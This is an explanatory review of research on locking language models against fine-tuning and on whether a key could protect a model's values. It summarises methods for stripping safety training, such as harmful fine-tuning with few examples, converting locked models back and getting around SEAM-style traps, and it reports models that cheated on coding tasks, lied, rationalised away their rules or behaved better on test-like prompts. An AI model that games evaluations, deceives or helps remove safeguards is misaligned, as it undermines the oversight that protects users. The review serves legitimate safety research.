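DLR-Lock exploits the fact that a very deep network needs much more memory for training than for use. A computer that only runs the network can discard each layer's signals as soon as the next layer has used them, while one that trains it has to keep these signals, or calculate them again, to work out the gradients.

DLR-Lock replaces the feed-forward part of every block in a language model with a long chain of thin layers. Each layer changes its input hᵢ slightly:

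hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢ · Uᵢ · σ(Vᵢ · norm(hᵢ))

In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, h has 1,024 numbers. The matrix V reduces them to 32, σ applies a simple curve to each, and U expands them to 1,024 again. α is a single learned number. One thin layer has 2 × 1,024 × 32 weights, plus 1,024 for the normalisation, which makes 66,560. The original feed-forward part has about 9.4 million, so a chain of 141 thin layers has about as many weights. During training, the computer must store at least 1,024 numbers per token for each of the 141 layers. This is still true if the chain is frozen and only the rest of the model is trained, because the gradients still pass through the chain.

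The owner first trains each chain separately to imitate the part it replaces, then trains all the chains together until the whole model's predictions match the original's.

The larger models lost a good deal of ability in this process. On MMLU exam questions, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and Qwen3-8B from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the losses to limited training and to not having Qwen's original training data. They also locked models they had trained themselves on the same data, and no score fell by more than 2.9 points. But those models scored about 25% on MMLU before locking, the score expected from guessing, so they had no such knowledge to lose.

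The locked model also runs more slowly. With specially written code, the locked Qwen3-8B took 1.21 times as long as the original to read a text of 32,768 tokens, and 3.46 times as long to read one of 1,024 tokens.

### What fine-tuning costs an outsider

Fine-tuning the locked Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text took at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the unlocked one to the same result, because the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens and had to calculate some signals twice. For the 1.7-billion-weight version, the figure was 13.3 times. However, the larger model got its best result at the learning rate at which the smaller one had broken down.

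The table shows how many times more data and time the locked version of Apple's own 8-billion-weight model needed on six kinds of text. The time figures for instructions and unsafe answers compare how long each model took to reach its own lowest loss. The rest compare how long both models took to reach the same result.

| Fine-tuning data | Training data needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.4× | 40× |
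| Instructions and answers | 1.5× | 16.5× |
| Unsafe answers | 1.9× | 16.9× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6× | 28.0× |
| Source code | 1.6× | 26.6× |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.9× | 14.7× |

The lock hinders retraining mainly by adding computing time. The locked model needed slightly fewer steps than the unlocked one to learn to classify film reviews. The training times probably overstate the delay for a skilled attacker, who could write faster training code once and share it. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that such code could never speed up training as much as their own code speeds up ordinary use, because training has to move far more data in and out of memory.

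The test with unsafe answers comes closest to an attack on a model's values. Fine-tuning made the locked model nearly as good as the unlocked one at predicting answers that reviewers had flagged as unsafe, with a lowest loss only about 0.05 higher. The researchers did not check how often either model wrote such answers.

Sakamoto and colleagues also varied the length of the chain from 142 layers to one, keeping the number of weights about the same. In every case the locked model stopped improving at about the same loss on Wikipedia text, which was higher than the unlocked model's. Depth therefore explains the extra time and memory, but not the poorer final result, which they attribute to the mismatch between the new parts and the old ones. Another possible cause is that the new parts had learned from only about 3 billion tokens, compared with 140 billion for the original model. If so, more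 training by the owner might weaken this part of the lock.

### Converting the model back

An attacker can also reverse the locking procedure by training ordinary feed-forward parts to imitate the chains and copying everything else from the locked model. This avoids the extra computation the lock adds to training, because the attacker only runs the chains and never trains them. Sakamoto and colleagues tried the attack on Qwen3-0.6B. The good result that needed the least computation took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ to lock the model. They estimate that the attack's computation equals about 50 ordinary fine-tuning runs, or a fifth of what is normally recommended for training a model of that size from scratch.

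Converting the model takes too much computation to be worthwhile for a single small fine-tuning job, but one person can do it and publish the result, and everyone else can then fine-tune that version with the usual amount of computation. The conversion would take only about five hours on one of the Nvidia H100 chips that the researchers used, assuming a plausible speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Larger models would take longer, roughly in proportion to their size if the attacker used the same amount of text.

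The owner has the text used to train and lock the model, which outsiders usually lack. To measure this advantage, the researchers repeated the conversion with different text and compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. After about four times as much computation as before, the converted model had a perplexity of 15.20 with the owner's text and 15.70 with a cleaned public collection of web pages. An attacker without the owner's text can therefore still convert the model, but less efficiently.

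Attackers also can't easily tell when they have finished. In the last stage of locking, the chains learn to compensate for one another's errors, so each one becomes less like the part it replaced. An ordinary feed-forward part that closely imitates a chain may therefore still differ from the original. Perplexity was still falling at the largest budget the researchers tried, so a full recovery would take more than they estimated.

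### Tests by other groups

SOPHON's results changed when the simulated thief used another optimiser, and safeguards for language models have had the same problem. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR, a method that also prepares a model by attacking it during training. Its designers tested it on dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They used 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other two fields, usually with 500 training steps. Most of these attacks removed the older safeguards. TAR held up better, but its resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights, and it was weaker against some learning rates outside the range used in its training.

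Qi, Wei and colleagues then independently examined such claims of durability in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to Sakamoto and colleagues, Qi and Wei's team broke existing defences with simple changes to the training settings. An attacker can vary these settings with almost no effort, so a designer has to defend against every reasonable combination.

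A review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (2026), found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences held for only several hundred when other groups attacked them. TamperBench is a set of standard tests meant to make such claims comparable, and its creators have run nine attacks on 21 models. Another recent paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

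DLR-Lock has some protection against this pattern because the structure of the network adds memory and computing time whatever settings the attacker chooses. Sakamoto and colleagues also tried several learning rates, a constant learning rate and low-rank adapters, and the locked model never matched the unlocked one. But they chose these attacks themselves, and no outside group appears to have published a test of DLR-Lock or AdaLoc.

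### What the owner keeps

Neither SOPHON nor DLR-Lock has a key that makes retraining easy again. An owner with only the released model would face the same obstacles as everyone else. The owner's advantage is having the unlocked original, which they can fine-tune without those obstacles, lock again and release as a new version. They lose this advantage if the original leaks.

Locking every new version can take a lot of computation. In the Qwen3-0.6B test, locking with DLR-Lock took about 40 times as much computation as the fine-tuning run. The owner could probably reduce this by starting from the previous version's chains, although the researchers did not test that.

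Sakamoto and colleagues also discuss a design from *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) that comes closer to a key for retraining. Before the model is first trained, its owner picks a secret subset of the weights, then trains the other weights to work around them. Outsiders who don't know the subset fine-tune all the weights together, which disturbs an arrangement that the model depends on. The owner could use the list of secret weights as a key to continue training in the original way.

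Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that the list would stay secret, because the size of the weights or how they respond to training might reveal it. They also point out that the tested models scored about 50% on two-choice tasks, with or without the lock. That is chance level, so the scores cannot show whether the lock harms performance.

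## Could a key protect values instead of performance?

The locks tested so far mostly protect what a model can do. Some people have also proposed them as a defence against misuse, citing Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights leaked online in 2023. If those weights had needed a key, people who downloaded them could not simply have run the model to write phishing messages. But a lock on use does not prevent misuse by people who have the key, and it does not suit a developer who wants everyone to have the model. Another suggestion is to make a wrong key permanently disable the weights, but a thief could get round this by keeping a spare copy of the file.

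### What a lock on values would have to do

Let M be the released model, P(M) its performance, and V(M) a score for how closely its behaviour matches the values its developer intended. A lock on values would have to meet three conditions:

- Open use: anyone can run M without a key, and P(M) is about the same as before locking.
- Resistance: if an outsider with a realistic budget turns M into M′, and V(M′) is clearly lower than V(M), then P(M′) is clearly lower than P(M) as well.
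- Correction: with the key, the developer can change the model's values at about the normal cost of training, without losing performance.

The attacker's budget matters because someone with unlimited money could train a new model with any values they liked. The baseline is also no longer training from scratch, because an attacker who wants a capable model with bad values can start from any unprotected model. The lock therefore protects only the locked model's lead in capability over the best unprotected one.

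Locks that restrict use, such as AdaLoc, fail the condition that anyone can run the model. SOPHON and DLR-Lock meet that condition, but their resistance to modification is limited and they have no key. No published experiment appears to have tested one model against all three conditions, so any claim about a lock that meets them all is an inference from tests of related methods.

### Making performance depend on intact values

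A passport network works well only with the right passport. A developer might similarly try to make a model's performance depend on its values staying intact, so that anyone who retrained the values would ruin the model.

Ordinary training creates only a weak link between a model's values and its performance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 3.27% to 94.91%. Its MMLU score fell only from 45.81% to 44.32%, and its accuracy on school science questions barely changed. Its score for open-ended conversation fell further, from 7.16 to 6.02 out of 10. After the same attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost less than 2 points on MMLU but almost 13 on the science questions. Both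 models became somewhat less capable but remained useful.

The developer would have to add a stronger link, for example by making the weights that govern a model's values also produce the scale factors that its other layers need, as a passport does. Retraining those weights would then change the factors and disrupt the model. But everyone who runs the model has the correct factors, because the model calculates them. An attacker could keep a frozen copy of the original weights to produce the factors and train a second copy to behave differently. This attack is an inference, since nobody seems to have built such a model.

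Researchers have built and tested models in which harmful training itself damages performance. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their method SEAM. It uses two gradients: gₐ, calculated on harmful answers, and g_b, calculated on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model until the two point in nearly opposite directions, by minimising

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(gₐ, g_b)

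The cosine is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposite. L_refuse teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. L_unlearn makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage along the way. The developer must have examples of the harm in advance. Wang, Zhu and Wang used 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and 4,000 ordinary ones.

For example, suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8. If an attacker takes a step of 0.1 down the gradient for harmful answers, the loss on those answers falls by about 0.1, but the loss on ordinary answers rises by about 0.08. Wang, Zhu and Wang report that their models stayed almost harmless under weak attacks and became useless under strong ones.

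The same arithmetic suggests how an attacker could get around this defense. If the attacker trains on harmful and ordinary answers together, the step follows gₐ + g_b, and each loss falls by about 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02. Learning the harmful answers takes about five times as many steps as it would with harmful answers alone, but the model also gets better at ordinary ones. Only exactly opposite gradients would block this method completely. The calculation holds for a single small step and is not a test of SEAM.

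Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) independently tested two related defences, CTRAP and SDD, in *A Few Steps Further*. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to output only an error token. SDD teaches a model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that unlearning this habit also damages its ability to follow instructions. The group applied these and four other defences to four language models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The model was more harmful after every run than at its release, and the average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

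Some models became harmful only when they also lost general ability, which is the goal of CTRAP and SDD. But the attacker trained them on harmful answers alone and didn't try to preserve that ability. The results don't show whether the models would still self-destruct if the attacker mixed in ordinary training data.

### A secret needed only for retraining

In another design, anyone could run the model, but retraining its values would require a secret. It is hard to find something that the developer needs for retraining and that a person with all the weights used to run the model lacks.

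Gradients cannot be that secret. If the loss for an input x and a desired answer y is L(θ; x, y), where θ stands for the weights, then calculus determines the gradient from θ, x and y. The attacker has the weights and chooses the examples. Even if the model contained an operation with no usable gradient, the attacker could estimate a slope by changing the weights slightly in some direction u and running the model twice:

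slope along u ≈ [L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu)] / 2ε

This is slow for a large model, but the attacker only needs to be able to run it. An attacker could also leave the difficult parts unchanged and train a low-rank adapter around them.

The developer does have advantages, such as the original training data, records of how training went and, with SOPHON or DLR-Lock, the original unlocked model. These make retraining easier for the developer, but nothing prevents outsiders from retraining the model without them. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update. The attacker can therefore study the finished defence before deciding how long to train.

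An outsider cannot produce the developer's digital signature. The developer could sign each approved version of the weights, and a chip could refuse to run any version without a valid signature. The developer could then issue corrections, but a model modified by anyone else would not run on that chip. An attacker could still run the modified model on an ordinary chip. To prevent this, the developer would have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, which is a use lock with a key in hardware. Anyone with an approved chip could then run the model.

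This analysis is an inference from how training works. No one appears to have published a test of a language model that anyone can run in full but that requires a key to retrain.

### A secret prompt that triggers safe behaviour

Wang, Li and colleagues tested a secret that protects behaviour directly. Their method, Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The customer supplies training examples but never receives the weights. The method reverses the usual purpose of a backdoor, because the hidden trigger makes the model behave safely:

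1. A customer uploads a set of training examples, some or all of which may be harmful.
2. The provider adds 11 safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. They cover 11 categories of prohibited use.
3. The provider puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens before the system prompt in each safety example, but not in the customer's examples.
4. After fine-tuning on both sets, the provider puts the secret prompt before every query, where customers cannot see it.

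If s is the system prompt, u the user's request, a the answer and k the secret prompt, training minimises

−Σ log p(a | s, u) − Σ log p(a | k + s, u)

where the first sum covers the customer's examples and the second covers the safety examples. The model learns to give harmful answers without k and refusals with it. Harmful examples may even strengthen the link, because they show the model what to do when k is absent.

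The table shows the results when the customer's data consisted of 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The third row for each model gives the results with the same 11 safety examples but without the secret prompt.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Harmful requests not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before fine-tuning | 1.11 | 3.27% | 45.81% |
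| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful examples only | 4.68 | 94.91% | 44.32% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety examples added | 2.49 | 34.91% | 45.30% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety examples with secret prompt | 1.22 | 3.64% | 45.21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Before fine-tuning | 1.25 | 5.45% | 67.87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful examples only | 4.86 | 75.64% | 66.18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Safety examples added | 4.55 | 60.00% | 66.51% |
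| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Safety examples with secret prompt | 1.73 | 14.91% | 66.37% |

The method restored Llama-2's safety almost completely, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still failed to refuse nearly three times as many harmful requests as before the attack. Wang, Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the protected models as about as safe as the originals. The safety examples covered the same 11 categories as the test, so the results show little about other kinds of behaviour.

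Further tests show that the secret prompt works because the model was trained with it. Removing the prompt from the protected Llama-2 raised the share of requests not refused from 3.64% to 26.18%. Adding it to a model trained on ordinary safety examples made almost no difference. Longer prompts worked better, up to about 150 tokens. Random tokens worked better than meaningful instructions of about the same length, possibly because they look unlike anything else in the training data.

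The researchers also mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones. When the ordinary examples were conversation summaries, the fine-tuned Llama-2 failed to refuse 72.00% of harmful requests without the defence and 10.55% with it. When they were database queries, the figures were 55.64% and 6.91%. The defence slightly lowered performance on both tasks.

This method meets all three conditions for a lock on values, as long as the model stays on the provider's server and the provider controls both the training and the prompt. Anyone can query the model, the provider can limit the damage from a customer's training data, and the provider can retrain the model at will.

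Releasing the weights removes both kinds of control. Outsiders can fine-tune the model without the safety examples and run it without the secret prompt. If the developer publishes the prompt for honest users to include, attackers can add it to their harmful training examples to teach the model to ignore it. Wang, Li and colleagues chose random tokens partly because a customer who guessed the prompt could break its link to safe behavior. They also say it is unclear whether their method would work in the developer's own safety training, before anyone else fine-tunes the model.

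Password-locked models, such as those trained with SudoLM, give extra abilities to people with the password, so a customer who wants those abilities has a reason to use it. But someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to include a prompt that makes the model refuse. A program that added the prompt automatically would not help, because an attacker with the weights could run them in a different program.

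### The main objection

The main objection applies to any lock on the values of a model that everyone can run:

1. A use lock withholds something that a model needs in order to work, so a thief must find it, replace it or rebuild the lost performance.
2. A model that anyone can run in full withholds nothing of this kind.
3. An attacker who wants to change its values adds new behaviour and can supply the examples.
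4. The attacker needs few examples and can keep most of the model's performance.
5. A lock therefore cannot make changing a model's values as difficult as recovering performance from a well-locked model.

A model locked with Deep-Lock is useless to a thief. Many other use locks withhold so little that a thief can find a substitute for what is missing, but the thief still has to find it. An openly released model already works, so an attacker can start training it on the new behaviour immediately. The attacker can write the training examples or generate them with another model, without learning any of the developer's secrets.

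The evidence that a few examples are enough is strongest for refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds absent from the examples. The researchers contrast the 100 or fewer examples in their attacks with the thousands or millions that developers use for safety training.

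They also removed refusals with ten examples that taught the model to put obedience to the user above everything else. The examples contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for harmful training data might have missed them. Even ordinary instruction data weakened refusals somewhat. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), also found that harmless examples could compromise a model's safety training, so a model's values can change without anyone intending it.

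*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why so little training is enough to undo safety training. The researchers found that models' predictions before and after safety training differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore learn to appear safe by changing how its answers begin, and an attacker can reverse that small change quickly. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

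Their proposed remedies make refusals less shallow. One trains models to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer, which makes some prompt-based attacks harder. Another resists fine-tuning by limiting how much the model's predictions for the first few tokens can change. But an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can leave out this limit.

Refusals may be a poor guide to how easily values in general can be changed. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer is usually in the model already, so removing refusals resembles unlocking a password-locked ability. Making a model consistently loyal to a new owner or dishonest in a particular way might take more training examples than removing refusals does. Honesty or concern for other people might be harder to remove than a habit of opening replies with an apology.

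### How well trained character survives

Developers also train models to follow a written description of good character, often called a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens to this training when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. They took gpt-oss-20b, a language model with openly released weights that writes out its reasoning before answering, and taught it five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses and be pro-American. The last two rules made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

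The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalise them for answering the same requests in plain language. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in mathematical form, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers, but the rate still reached 65%.

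Character training therefore delayed the change without preventing it. The rule against harm may not have caused the delay, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted about as long. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b, so they had not simply forgotten the rules. One of them described a makeshift knife as just a small weapon. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not come close to restoring the old refusals, which suggests that a secret prompt would not work well if it only reminded a retrained model of its values.

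Some of the models' character did survive outside the behaviour the researchers rewarded. After the harmful-request training, the character-trained models lied barely more often than before on MASK, a test of honesty, while gpt-oss-20b lied more. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat, but on unrelated writing tasks they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, while the preference for America often weakened.

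An OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on fifteen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice and measured how far its scores fell, compared with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning.

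| Test | Fall in the trait-trained model | Fall in the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| General misalignment | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour. The trait training may not be the only reason, because any long period of reinforcement learning might have limited the spread somewhat. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

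In models without such protection, narrow training can have wide effects. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to be malicious, to flatter or to make things up, using examples from a single subject, and the models behaved the same way in other subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 40 steps of training on insecure code made models misaligned on unrelated questions, but when training stopped after 8 steps, they had learned the task and were still aligned.

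Together, the experiments by Khursheed's and Jagadeesh's groups suggest that good character protects a model better against accidental damage than against deliberate attacks. An attacker can train directly for one particular change, or use a wider set of examples to produce a general one. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Baines and colleagues, who found that a small share of conflicting examples erased the effects of an earlier kind of alignment training. In other studies they cite, the effects of character or honesty training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning did not reward the opposite behaviour.

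### Would raising the cost be enough?

A defender of locks can accept all this and reply that a breakable lock is still useful. If changing a model's values took ten times as much work, some attackers would give up and careless users would do less damage. The delay would also give other people time to notice a dangerous model and prepare for its misuse.

Zloczower and colleagues found some support for this view. One defence, VAA, kept one of the four models, Zephyr-7B, from becoming very harmful at any point in training, and most of the other defences delayed the damage. But protection varied greatly between models. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended within 0.013 of the undefended version's harmfulness score.

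Multiplying the attacker's work gives limited protection because the attack takes so little work to begin with. Ten times the price of the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo is still less than $2, and ten times six training steps is 60. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on adversarial examples that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. A good use lock can leave a thief with as much work as training a new model. To provide comparable protection, a lock on values would have to multiply the attacker's work by thousands or millions.

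As with DLR-Lock, one successful attacker can also publish the result for everyone else. A lock that only makes the values harder to change therefore protects better against accidents than against attacks. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service does not want to remove its honesty and will not put extra effort into doing so. Preventing such accidental damage would be useful, but it requires only robust training, not a key.

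### Why values are harder to score than accuracy

A researcher can score an image classifier by showing it labelled pictures and counting the correct answers. No comparable set of correct answers exists for a model's values, which cover how it behaves across many situations, including ones nobody has thought to test.

A developer who checks only one score can wrongly conclude that a model's values are intact. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b refused every harmful request in a standard set when the request was in plain language, and it still refused nearly all of them after the harmful-request training. But it now gave harmful answers to 82% of the requests in mathematical form, up from 8%, and it lied more often on MASK. Its ability to follow instructions had fallen only slightly.

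If a developer had protected this model with a trap like SEAM's, using harmful requests in plain language as the examples of what to prevent, training the model to be deceptive might not have triggered the trap. That training need not push the weights in the direction that training on those examples would. The usual tests would not have warned the developer either. A lock can reliably prevent only the changes that its designer can describe and measure, and an attacker is not limited to those.

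A higher score can also be misleading. The model trained by Jagadeesh and colleagues refused 23.9% of prompts in their alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for a similar model without the trait training. Some of those refusals might have been unhelpful, so a higher refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers therefore also compared the models on prompts that both had answered, and the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

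Combining many tests into one score does not fully solve the problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how tests of honesty, cheating, scheming and other behaviour ranked a range of OpenAI models. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. A good result on one test was therefore only weak evidence of a good result on another. Still, a single common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, which is more than chance would explain. The researchers started from the view that alignment is not obviously a single measurable quantity, but they take this shared variation as a sign that different aligned behaviours may have common causes.

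The trait training also improved scores less on prompts from real users. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points across 53 tests, but 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used real users' prompts. Models may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, or the real prompts may have been harder to improve on. Either way, a score from artificial prompts may overstate how well a model's values would hold up in ordinary use.

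Larger and more varied tests help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* replaced an earlier set of 8 questions with 240 prompts in 8 categories of misalignment. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested each character-trained model against several constitutions, including ones it had not learned, which can reveal when training for one set of values changes another. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave character-trained models an answer written without the trained character and asked them to continue. The models usually returned to character, but this test covers only misleading conversations, not changes to the weights.

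### When the protected values are wrong

A lock that resists harmful changes may also resist good ones. Developers make mistakes both in choosing a model's values and in training the model to have them. In simulated work tasks, two of the three models that Khursheed and colleagues put through character training took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. If their developer had locked in those values and then lost the key, the fault would have stayed, because the lock would have hindered users trying to repair the model as much as attackers trying to corrupt it.

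Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model to stay open to correction because people may specify its goals badly or be unsure what they want. In their tests, instructions to act as a harmful medical adviser affected their model less than the comparison model, while instructions to act as a careful one helped both about equally. Their model therefore comes close to accepting improvement while resisting corruption. But this approach depends on the model recognising which instructions are good, whereas a key would identify who is giving them. A model with mistaken values might resist a correction because it looked harmful. Recent models also scored relatively poorly on openness to correction.

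A developer could keep several copies of the key to avoid losing it, but each extra copy would make theft more likely. Cryptographers have a standard method of splitting a key so that, for example, any three of five organisations can restore it together. This would reduce both risks, but the organisations would have to agree on what counts as a correction. Even with the key, the developer could correct only the next release. Copies that people had already downloaded would keep the mistaken values until their users chose to replace them.
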